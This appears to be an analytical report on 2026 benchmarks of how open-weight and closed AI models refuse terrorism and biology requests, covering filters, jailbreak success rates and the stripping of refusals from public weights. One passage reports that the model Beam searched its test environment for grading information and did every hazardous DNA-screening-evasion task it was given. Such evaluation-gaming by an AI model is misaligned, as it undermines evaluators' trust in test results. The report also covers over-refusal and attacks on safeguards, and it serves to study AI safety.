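Developers have had little time to check the findings. Tech Against Terrorism sent them to the companies on 8 October, according to CBS News, and newspapers published them the next day. Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that the benchmark was welcome but should be "one signal amongst many". Repeating it should be affordable, since Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, put its cost at $500.

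### The effect of the stated purpose

In both runs, models gave far more help to someone who claimed to be a researcher than to someone who stated a violent purpose, even though the request was the same.

| | July pilot | October run |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purposes | Harm, none given, research | Declared terrorism, covert operation, safety research |
| Models in the average | All 27, including two stripped | Standard models only |
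| Help when the purpose was violent | 17% | 1.9% |
| Help when the purpose was research | 42% | 16.9% |
| Increase in percentage points | 25 | 15 |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 8.9 |

In the October figures, a typical standard model gave usable answers to about four of the 209 requests when the user said they were a terrorist, and to about 35 of the same requests when the user said they were a safety researcher. CBS News reports that the increase for open-weight models was more than seven to eight times.

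The increase in percentage points was smaller in October than in July, even though the ratio was much higher than July's 2.5. The October ratio is so high because its denominator, the amount of help the models gave to declared terrorists, was very small. The higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that the problem has become much worse since July.

The stripped models also lowered the ratio in the pilot, because they complied with almost everything and so raised the figures for both purposes by about the same amount. Without them, under the same assumptions as before, the pilot's 17% falls to about 11% and its 42% to about 38%, which raises the ratio from 2.5 to about 3.5. That is still well below 8.9, but it explains some of the difference.

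Another likely reason is the wording. The hostile user in the pilot expressed a wish to cause harm, while the one in October explicitly said he was a terrorist, which makes a request very easy to refuse. The two runs also used different models and requests, and nobody has published a comparison showing how much each change contributed.

Tech Against Terrorism concludes, according to The National, that the models seem to react to users' stated reasons for asking rather than to what they ask for. Hadley says a model has been made polite but not safe if it refuses a user who claims to be a terrorist and answers one who claims to be a researcher.

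As the organisation says, a request's stated purpose strongly affects how models respond, but its results show that the content matters too. If responses depended only on stated purpose, the models would have helped the user presented as a safety researcher nearly every time, but in October they gave that user no usable answer to 83% of requests.

The pilot's results on explosives support the same conclusion. Suppose a third of the explosives requests stated a harmful purpose, a third gave no purpose, and a third came from supposed researchers. If the models had refused every request in the first two groups and none in the third, they would have refused 67% overall. They refused 80%, so they must also have refused at least 40% of the requests from supposed researchers. For explosives, at least, many models therefore refused because of what the user was asking for.

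The same can't be said of improvised chemical weapons and firearms acquisition. A model that refused only when the user declared a harmful purpose, and answered in the other two cases, would refuse a third of the time, which is about the rate the pilot found. The stated purpose may therefore decide the outcome for these weapons and matter much less for explosives, although a mixture of models that always refuse and models that never do could produce the same average. Testing this would require refusal rates for each subject broken down by purpose, but the pilot's press release gives only the separate totals.

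The press release doesn't report how often models helped in the pilot's middle version, in which the user gave no purpose. If the three versions were equally common, and the overall figure of 32% measures the same thing as the 17% and the 42%, the rate was about 37%. Claiming to be a researcher would then have raised it by only about five percentage points, while declaring a harmful purpose would have lowered it by about 20.

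If this estimate is roughly right, the models answered fairly freely by default and less often when a user stated bad intentions, and claiming to be a researcher did not make them much more likely to answer. DW and the press release make different comparisons, both correct. DW compares the research figure of 42% with the overall 32%, which makes the effect of claiming to be a researcher look modest, while the press release compares it with 17%, which makes the effect look dramatic.

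The 1.9% and 17% figures are for users who announce that they are attackers. Real attackers have no reason to do that, so these are the wrong figures to quote as evidence that a model is safe. The results for neutral and research requests are closer to what a real attacker would get by asking plainly. The October run replaced the neutral version with one in which the user presented the request as a covert operation, so it doesn't provide an updated figure for a user who simply asks.

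## How often do open-weight models refuse requests about pathogens and toxins?

Between April and July 2026, researchers tested 52 language models on 398 dangerous biology prompts. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of them, and the worst refused about one in 18. Some newer open-weight models seem to do better. But refusals in biology are harder to interpret than refusals of bomb-making requests, because a model can easily refuse too many biology requests as well as too few.

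### Why biology questions are harder to judge

Most people who ask about dangerous viruses are students, doctors and scientists, so a model that refuses every such request inconveniences many people with good reasons to ask. Someone developing a vaccine has to understand how a virus grows and infects cells, and an attacker would need some of the same knowledge. Biologists call legitimate research that someone could readily turn to harm "dual-use research of concern". In contrast, few people have a good reason to ask how to make a bomb at home, so refusing all of those requests inconveniences almost nobody.

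It is often hard to tell from a request's wording whether it is dangerous. In RefusalBench, the biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues, two prompts about designing a protein that binds to a target can differ only in whether the target is a human protein or a bacterial toxin. The person asking about the toxin may be working on an antidote, and a model that refused every request naming a toxin would block that work. But if the model ignored the name, it would miss some dangerous requests.

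It therefore matters a lot who is asking. A virologist in a supervised laboratory should get answers that an anonymous stranger should not.

### How BioTIER sorts requests

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts 542 prompts into three sets according to who should receive an answer. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts by hand, and each went through three rounds of expert review.

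| Set | Prompts | Subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The small part of biology most useful for causing a catastrophe | Only vetted researchers who are testing safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Legitimate research that others could exploit, including a group of 26 prompts on toxins | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and harmless questions about sensitive topics | Everyone |

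"DURC" stands for dual-use research of concern. Models should refuse the first 398 prompts in the table when an ordinary user asks. Of the 144 harmless prompts, 60 are deliberately close to the boundary, on topics such as epidemiology and the history of biological weapons programmes.

The rule for the Biomedical DURC set doesn't work well for open-weight models because it assumes that someone can verify scientists and give them a more permissive version. Nobody can do that for a user who has downloaded the weights, so the developer has to choose one policy for everybody, either frustrating legitimate researchers by refusing these prompts or giving the material to anyone who asks. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the Catastrophe Avoidance material from the training data altogether, which makes more sense for an open release because it doesn't depend on knowing the user.

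Each model received each prompt ten times, as a single plain question with no tools and no jailbreak attempt. Three AI judges decided whether each reply contained the substance of what was requested. If it did, the reply counted as an answer, even if it was incomplete or came with warnings. A reply that offered only general background counted as a refusal.

The judges did not check whether the answers were correct, so Marshall and colleagues describe their figures as an upper limit on the information a user could get.

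### The results for open-weight models

Among the open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest average refusal rate on the dangerous prompts, at 47.1%. The smaller GPT-oss 20B refused 37.1%, and Z.AI's GLM 5.2 refused 33.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of all 52 models, at 5.6%. A closed model had the highest, at 96.4%.

Because an average can hide a lot of inconsistency between runs, the table below shows how many of the 398 dangerous prompts each model refused in at least seven of its ten runs, calculated from the paper's breakdown of failures. It includes Mistral Large 3, which has public weights but is missing from the paper's list of open-weight models.

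| Model | Prompts reliably refused (of 398) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 164 | 41% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 129 | 32% |
| GLM 5.2 | 114 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 106 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74 | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 61 | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55 | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | about 36 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 5% |

These shares are lower than the averages because a prompt that a model refuses in six runs out of ten raises the model's average but doesn't count as reliably refused. The share of reliably refused prompts is more relevant to a downloaded model, since its user can repeat a question as often as they like.

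In each of the three families with two versions tested, the newer model refused more prompts. Refusals rose from 19 prompts to 76 for DeepSeek, from 55 to 74 for Kimi and from 61 to 106 for Qwen. This suggests that open-weight models are not simply getting more permissive as they get more capable. It doesn't prove that the developers improved their safety training, because the paired models also differ in other ways, such as size.

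Every model in the table except Kimi K2.5 answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts, and Kimi K2.5 answered between 95% and 98%. Their low scores therefore didn't come from confusion about what is harmless. All of them could refuse many more requests before over-refusal became a serious problem for biologists.

One subject in the Catastrophe Avoidance set, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, has 12 prompts, and no open-weight model reliably refused any of them. Even the best closed model reliably refused only six. Developers may all have overlooked this topic, or the experts who wrote the benchmark may disagree with developers about which requests models should refuse. All 52 models reliably refused ten other prompts, nine of them from the Catastrophe Avoidance set.

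A single permissive model undoes much of the benefit of other models' caution. In BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding every other model in the study raised the total only to 388. In FORTRESS, however, choosing the most harmful reply from 26 models clearly raised the risk score. BioTIER counts only whether a model answered. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers could be wrong, so an attacker might still prefer a more knowledgeable model that refuses more often.

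### Beam's higher score

In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI introduced Beam, its first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Its refusal rate was the second highest among the 13 open-weight models the company tested, behind Meta's Muse Glimmer (77.1%) and ahead of GPT-oss 120B (61.3%). None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

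Beam's 64.6% is not directly comparable with the scores from SecureBio's paper. Reflection AI and SecureBio both used the March 2026 version of BioTIER, with the same 542 prompts, but what should be the same model, GPT-oss 120B, refused 61.3% of the dangerous prompts in Reflection AI's test and 47.1% in SecureBio's.

Reflection AI ran each prompt three times instead of ten, which is unlikely to explain much of the gap because an average over 398 prompts is fairly stable even with three runs. The judges are a more likely cause. SecureBio used small closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Reflection AI used three open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-oss 120B. All three were also among the models being compared, so GPT-oss 120B helped grade its own replies. Reflection AI also counted empty replies as refusals, whereas SecureBio first checked whether the model's written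 reasoning contained the substance of an answer. The two models may also have run with different settings.

The safest comparison is within Reflection AI's own results, where Beam's refusal rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than GPT-oss 120B's. If SecureBio's method lowered Beam's score by the same 14 points, Beam would refuse roughly 50% of the prompts, though a different judge could affect the two models differently. This suggests that Beam is only slightly better than the best open-weight model in SecureBio's study, and that the apparent jump from refusing less than half of the dangerous prompts to nearly two-thirds overstates the progress. Muse Glimmer's lead of almost 16 points over GPT-oss 120B is better evidence of progress.

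Reflection AI reports that Beam refused 62.9% of the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts and 67.3% of the Biomedical DURC prompts. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a well-designed policy should produce clearly more refusals on the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts, which are more dangerous. Beam seems to have learned to refuse many sensitive biology requests without learning to distinguish the most dangerous ones.

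These refusals matter more because Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models, though four others were within about a point of it. SecureBio's reference score for human experts on that test is 31%.

The score also comes from the company that made the model, and SecureBio gives developers access to the prompts before release. SecureBio withheld some prompts to detect whether anyone had trained on the rest. A score on the withheld prompts, graded by SecureBio's own judges, would be much better evidence about Beam.

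### Refusing a lot without telling requests apart

RefusalBench addresses scientists' concern that models will refuse to help with their work. It has 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same task but name different targets. The benign prompt names an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt names a protein from a pathogen that requires special precautions, and the dual-use prompt names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. If a model refuses one prompt in a group and answers another, the target is probably the reason.

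Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026, using some control prompts that were plainly harmful and included no research purpose. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, open-weight models from developers in three different countries, each refused these 15 prompts only once in 75 trials. The table shows the results for eight of the open-weight models, including J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones.

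| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J | Control prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.064 | 89.3% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 0.085 | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 0.064 | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.004 | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.004 | 1.3% |
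| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues argue that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly. Kimi K2.6, for example, would rank as the safest model in the study by refusal rate, since it refused 94.6% of all the prompts, but its J is close to zero because it refused nearly as many benign prompts as dual-use ones. The closed model Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate, with 46.3%, but it had the highest J, 0.787, because it refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and only 3.0% of the benign ones.

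This is a sound argument against using the refusal rate alone, but J also has a weakness. It counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, even though those prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a model that helps someone design a protein to bind a toxin has not clearly done anything wrong.

Nemotron 3 Super's J, which measures how well it distinguishes safe requests from dangerous ones, depends almost entirely on which safe prompts are used. It was 0.064 with the dual-use prompts but rose to 0.889, the third highest in the study, when Weidener and colleagues recalculated it with the control prompts. Nemotron refused most of the plainly harmful requests and helped with nearly everything else, which is arguably what an open-weight model should do. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is the harder test. The control prompts seem more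 relevant to whether a model would help an attacker, although 15 prompts are too few for a precise ranking.

Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 do badly whichever version is used. The first two, and a model closely related to DeepSeek V3.2, also refused few of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, so the poor results don't depend on one team's choice of questions.

Many of the other models gave partial help. On the dual-use prompts, DeepSeek R1 never refused outright but gave incomplete answers in 36.2% of trials, and Nemotron did so in 32.8%. However, across the nine models that showed this pattern, the judges linked only about a third of the partial answers to safety concerns. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as missing information, so it would be wrong to count every partial answer as hedged.

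### Why Kimi's results conflict

In RefusalBench, Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, including 91.5% of the benign prompts. But in BioTIER, it reliably refused only 19% of the dangerous prompts and answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones.

Kimi may have refused so often on RefusalBench because it is unusually sensitive to protein design, the only subject the benchmark covers. Or a host's filter may have produced many of the refusals, since RefusalBench counts blocked replies as refusals. Kimi K2.6 also had a low refusal rate on Reflection AI's BioTIER test, no higher than 35.9%, so the RefusalBench figure looks like the exception. Running both sets of prompts on the published weights with no filter could settle the question.

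A host can make a permissive model more cautious without retraining it by changing the system prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model). When Weidener and colleagues tried different system prompts on Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1, refusal rates changed mainly when the prompt told the models to decline anything that could help create a harmful biological agent.

Comparisons over time also need caution. Closed models can change without a new version number, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did between two BioTIER runs a few weeks apart. An open-weight model's published weights stay the same, so any change in its score must come from the host, the settings or the judges.

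### Questions and tasks

Most of these results concern single questions, but people increasingly use models as agents that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, reported that GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the biology tasks in its evaluation.

Whether GLM-5.2's refusal rate of zero in SaferAI's tests is alarming depends on the tasks. Tests of biological ability often consist of work that a legitimate scientist might request, and a good model should refuse none of it. On one set of advanced biology questions in Reflection AI's tests, for example, Beam's refusal rate of 4.9% was the second highest of the 13 models, so a rate of zero on similar material would be normal. If SaferAI's tasks resembled BioTIER's dangerous prompts, a rate of zero would be much worse than GLM-5.2's refusal rate of 33.4% in SecureBio's study. The zero alone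 doesn't show which kind of task SaferAI used, so it is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 never refuses dangerous requests, and the BioTIER result shows that it sometimes does.

Reflection AI gave Beam three attempts at each of ten tasks that involved getting hazardous DNA sequences past suppliers' screening. Under BioTIER's rules, a model should refuse to help any ordinary user with this. Beam refused none of the tasks, although it had refused 62.9% of the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts when they were asked as plain questions.

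Beam averaged 27.9% on these tasks and came eleventh out of 13, so its willingness to do them didn't amount to reliable help. It also searched its test environment for information about how the evaluators would grade it, so it may have treated the exercise as a test with no real consequences. Even so, a model that declines most dangerous questions may still carry out a dangerous task, and a refusal rate based only on questions wouldn't show this.

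## Do closed models refuse more reliably, and why?

The results of two of the main tests from 2026 seem to conflict. In BioTIER, SecureBio's benchmark of dangerous and harmless biology requests, the best closed model refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused 47.1%. But in Tech Against Terrorism's October run, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, according to CBS News.

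Part of the disagreement arises because the BioTIER figures are for the best model of each kind, while the statement about Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark is about open and closed models in general. The best performers on that benchmark were also closed, since the only two models that passed came from Anthropic.

Refusal rates also varied widely among the closed models in BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues report that eight Claude models refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts, but Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% and OpenAI's GPT-4 series about 11% to 26%. At least a dozen closed models refused less often than the open-weight GPT-oss 120B, which refused 47.1%. A few closed models refused far more often than any open model, but many of the others had refusal rates within the open models' range.

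The tests also differ in which models they include, which subjects they cover, whether their prompts state a purpose, and whether they count a company's filters as part of the model, and any of these differences could matter.

### The choice of models

BioTIER's closed models include some as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes closed models look worse on average than the ones people now use. Tech Against Terrorism ranked 134 models, including small and old ones, while BioTIER covered 52. Adding or removing a few dozen weak open or closed models could create or erase a difference between the two groups' averages.

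Comparing models from the same developer avoids some of this problem. GPT-oss 120B refused about as often as OpenAI's closed GPT-5 mini (46.9%) and much less often than the full GPT-5 (73.4%). Anthropic's small closed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused 41.1% of the time. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't by itself produce a high refusal rate.

The choice of models can't explain everything, though. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B reliably refused only 11% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. The models differ, and the benchmarks calculate their scores differently, but a gap this large within one model family suggests that the requests themselves matter a lot.

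### Subject matter and declared intent

BioTIER covers only biology, where the leading developers of closed models have put much of their safety effort. According to a commentary in Time, AI safety work concentrates on pandemic viruses and gives much less attention to chemical weapons, improvised explosives and pathogens that don't spread between people. If that is right, closed models should have their largest lead in biology and a smaller one on Tech Against Terrorism's test, which also covers radicalisation and fake charities.

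This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The best test would give the same models biology and terrorism prompts written in the same style, which neither benchmark does. FORTRESS, which covered many subjects in 2025, also found open and closed models mixed together in its ranking, but the models it tested are now old.

Declared intent probably also hides some of the difference between open and closed models. In one of the October run's three rounds, the user announced that he was a terrorist, and standard models gave usable help only 1.9% of the time. When nearly every model refuses, the refusal rates of open and closed models can't differ much. If a closed model and an open one differed by 30 percentage points in one round and not at all in the other two, their average refusal rates would differ by only 10 points.

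BioTIER's prompts range from explicit requests to indirect ones set inside a research scenario, so a model often has to recognise the danger from the biology. That leaves more room for models to differ. In the October run, claiming to be a researcher helped about as much with standard models overall as with open-weight ones, so closed models are probably no better at ignoring a false excuse.

### Whether filters count

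BioTIER counted an exchange as a refusal whenever a company's API reported blocking it. This is the right rule for measuring what a customer can get. But a closed model's score then reflects both the model's own behaviour and any filter around it, whereas an open-weight model often has no filter.

A developer's choice of safeguards can lead to very different refusal rates among its own closed models. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the uneven results within the Claude family to AI Safety Level 3, a package of stronger protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from filters and how much from training.

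Unlike BioTIER, the cloud company Ubicloud excluded prompts that a provider blocked before they reached the model. It found that open models matched its closed baseline on standard safety tests. The result needs independent confirmation because a cloud company may benefit if customers trust open models, but it is what one would expect if filters account for much of closed models' lead.

Ubicloud's method has its own bias. It leaves out the prompts that a closed model's filter blocks, which makes the model look worse because its score omits the easiest refusals. If a filter blocked the 50 most blatant of 100 harmful prompts and the closed model declined 30 of the remaining 50, it would score 60%. An open model that behaves identically but has no filter would decline the 50 blatant prompts itself, as well as the same 30, and score 80%.

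### What happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Marshall and colleagues tested four closed models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. The table shows the share of dangerous prompts each model refused.

| Model | May | July | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
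| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |

SecureBio reports that Gemini's refusal rate rose by almost 30%, by which it means percentage points. The relative increase was about 62%, and the share of dangerous prompts Gemini answered fell by about half, from 54.5% to 26.5%.

Over the same weeks, the share of refusals that came from Google's API rather than from the model itself rose from zero in May to almost 100% by July. The share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the API was blocking harmful requests without blocking many harmless ones.

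Gemini's safeguards in July were arguably better at separating dangerous prompts from harmless ones than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest refusal rate. Claude refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts but also 23.7% of the harmless ones, mostly innocent questions on topics close to dangerous ones. The gap between those two rates, J, is about 0.73 for Claude and was between roughly 0.70 and 0.74 for Gemini. Anyone worried mainly about catastrophe would still choose Claude, because it refused more of the dangerous prompts.

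Google hasn't published Gemini's weights. If it did, people running the model on their own computers would probably see it refuse about 45.5% of requests, as it did in May, assuming Google changed nothing inside the model between May and July. That rate is slightly below GPT-oss 120B's. Gemini would lose its 28-point gain and most of its lead over open-weight models.

The July figures don't show that the model itself had stopped refusing, because when an interface blocks a request first, nobody sees how the model would have responded. Google could also have adjusted the model at the same time, which would make the May result a less reliable guide to how the model behaved in July.

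Nearly all of Gemini's July refusals came from the interface, so Google's blocks alone must have stopped close to 73% of the dangerous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 refuses 5.6% by itself, but a cloud service with equally good blocks might raise that to about Gemini's rate.

Grok and GPT-5.5 moved in the other direction, and Marshall and colleagues link all three shifts to changes in API-level and model-level safeguards. By July, GPT-5.5 was only about five points ahead of GPT-oss 120B. Closed models can therefore refuse more often than open ones and still be less predictable, because their developers can tighten or loosen the safeguards without telling anyone.

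### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Researchers lack a standard way to deal with filters. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose a rule for handling filters, and their choice can determine which models rank higher.

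The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The company says it tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally with no filter, to simulate how a motivated person could use each model.

The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. One is a version of FORTRESS, and another, written by Artificial Analysis, tests whether models keep refusing under common forms of manipulation. The requests concern harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. These include cyberattacks, self-harm and child safety as well as CBRNE weapons, so a model's overall score doesn't measure how it handles weapons requests.

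Each score is a mean of two rates, weighted towards refusals. If R is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, C is the percentage of harmless requests it answers, and w is the weight on refusals, an ordinary weighted mean of this kind has the form:

Score = w × R + (1 − w) × C, with w greater than one half

The weight given to refusals can change how models rank. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a relaxed model refuses 80% and answers 98%. With equal weights, the relaxed model scores higher, at 89 to 87.5. If refusals count twice as much as answers, the strict model scores higher, at 90 to 86. Such a weighting favours closed models like Claude, which refuse often and sometimes refuse harmless requests.

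It is fair to test closed models with their filters and open models without any when the question is what a member of the public can get out of each model. Adding a filter to the open models would overstate their protection, because a malicious user would leave it out.

The overall score is a poor way to judge which developer trained its model better, because a poorly trained model behind a strong filter could outscore a well-trained model with no filter. It is also a poor guide for a hospital or bank that plans to run an open model behind its own filter, because it would understate how often that system refuses. Artificial Analysis also looks separately at whether refusals came from the API or the model, which is more useful for both purposes.

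The index favors open models in one respect, because it tests the weights as published, with their trained refusals intact, when a motivated person could download a version with the refusals removed. The scores for closed models therefore come close to what such a person would face, but the scores for open models apply only to someone who doesn't look for a more compliant copy.

### Chemical and biological requests under attack

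Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety startup launched in December 2026, tests whether models still refuse when researchers try to manipulate them into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The researchers try both single messages and longer conversations, and estimate the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each of the two tests covers 54 models, and Gray Swan keeps the prompts private.

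Attempts against Google's closed Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% of the time for biological weapons. The chemical figure for OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%. Gemini's two rates are too close to support the idea that developers of closed models guard against biological misuse but neglect chemical misuse, although one recent model isn't enough to settle the question. The test covers chemical weapons in general and does not cover explosives.

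These rates are for a single attempt. If attempts were fully independent, at least one of 15 attempts on chemical weapons would succeed about 19% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 59% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

According to the same report, open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. In a test that gave attackers 15 attempts to take control of an AI agent through hostile content, they succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. The test measured how easily an outsider can override a model's training, not how models respond to weapons requests. Closed models also differ widely. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the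 nonprofit FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to find a reliable attack on each of four closed models. It found such attacks for less than $300 on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those models above $14,000.

The Gemini result is a reason not to judge a model only by how often it refuses direct questions. FAR.AI published its findings on 29 July, four weeks after Gemini refused 73.5% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. FAR.AI may have run some of its tests before Google added the new blocks. Even so, blocks that stop most direct questions don't necessarily stop someone who is trying to get around them.

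### How far open models lag behind

A closed model's refusals protect the public only when people can't get the same help elsewhere. The capability gap between open and closed models therefore matters as much as the gap in refusal rates.

Marshall and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism likewise says that some models stripped of their safeguards are only months behind the most advanced ones. SecureBio concludes from the four-month figure that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available.

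Suppose a closed model could correctly answer 80% of an attacker's questions but refuses 96% of all the questions, while an open model could correctly answer only 60% but refuses 6%. If each model refuses questions it could answer correctly as often as those it couldn't, the attacker gets correct answers to about 3% of the questions from the closed model and 56% from the open one. The less capable model is far more useful to the attacker because the models' refusal rates differ much more than the share of questions they could answer correctly.

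In BioTIER, at least one of the four closed models tested in July answered about 60% of the dangerous prompts, though Claude Opus 4.8 answered none. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% on its own. The closed models' answers could still contain more accurate information than DeepSeek's.

Marshall and colleagues write that the 96% refusal rate of their top-ranked model matters far less if a comparably capable model with a 6% refusal rate is easy to obtain. But their lowest-ranked model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the 6% rate, isn't comparable in capability to the best closed models of 2026. GLM 5.2, a newer open model, refuses more often but still answers about two-thirds of the prompts.

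The argument also fails for questions that only the best closed models can answer correctly. For those questions, the safeguards on closed models provide protection until an open model can answer them correctly too.

Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months may be too short. It predates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, either of which could have widened the gap, while new open releases could have narrowed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year. The lag that matters here is in practical biology and chemistry, and it may differ from the lag on general benchmarks.

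For older closed models, the exact length of the lag makes little difference. Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to a model in May 2025. An open model of similar general ability was available by about September 2025 if open models lag by four months, or by about May 2026 if they lag by a year. Either way, by the end of 2026 an attacker no longer needed to get past Anthropic's safeguards to use a model of that ability.

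The length of the lag between closed and open models matters much more for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. Marshall and colleagues say its safeguards reflect evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. A similar open model would have arrived around September 2026 if the lag is four months, but wouldn't arrive until about May 2027 if it is a year. Until a similar open model arrived, Claude would be withholding help that people couldn't get from any model they could download.

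## Can refusals be made to last once the weights are public?

In October 2026, Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. A copy altered to remove its refusals scored about 3, according to CBS News. No published method reliably prevents people from removing refusals. Researchers have tried to train refusals that survive changes to the weights, but most of these attempts failed when other people tested them. Leaving hazardous text out of the training data has worked much better in biology. The refusals can still be removed, but their loss matters less because the model knows less about the hazardous material.

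### What stripping changes

Stripping a model removes the habit of refusing that it learned late in training. It leaves most of the model's knowledge in place and teaches it nothing new about weapons. The loss of refusals can be almost total. In the July pilot, the two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Such figures measure only willingness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured willingness and competence together. It put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some innocent, such as further training on harmless text. An automatic grader scored each model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. To make sure the altered models still worked, the study counted only those that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a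 test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Within that limit, at least one kind of tampering raised every model's score above 0.74. Some models already scored high before tampering, such as a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at 0.64. The 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters. In a smaller trial, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so there was no sign that larger models are safer.

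Stripping out refusals can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and looked only for the most harmful-sounding version, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged complies with nearly every request but gives little correct information, and the grader still scores it highly because its answers sound specific and convincing. The damage is avoidable, since undefended models of about this size reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90 while staying within the limit. Some of the stripped copies on the internet are probably close to useless and others nearly as able as the originals, and a downloader can't tell which from the label.

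Refusals can also weaken by accident. Harmless further training of the kind a hospital or bank might do to adapt a model to its own documents also raised the harmfulness scores, with very little loss of ability.

### How many stripped models there are

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. By late September, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

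The almost fivefold difference between the two counts does not measure growth over the summer, because "abliterated" refers to one way of removing refusals, while the later count covers anything advertised as unrestricted. Several repositories, which are folders of files, may also hold the same model in different formats. The tenfold rise since 2024 is better evidence of growth because it is based on one label on one site, although part of it could reflect the label becoming more popular.

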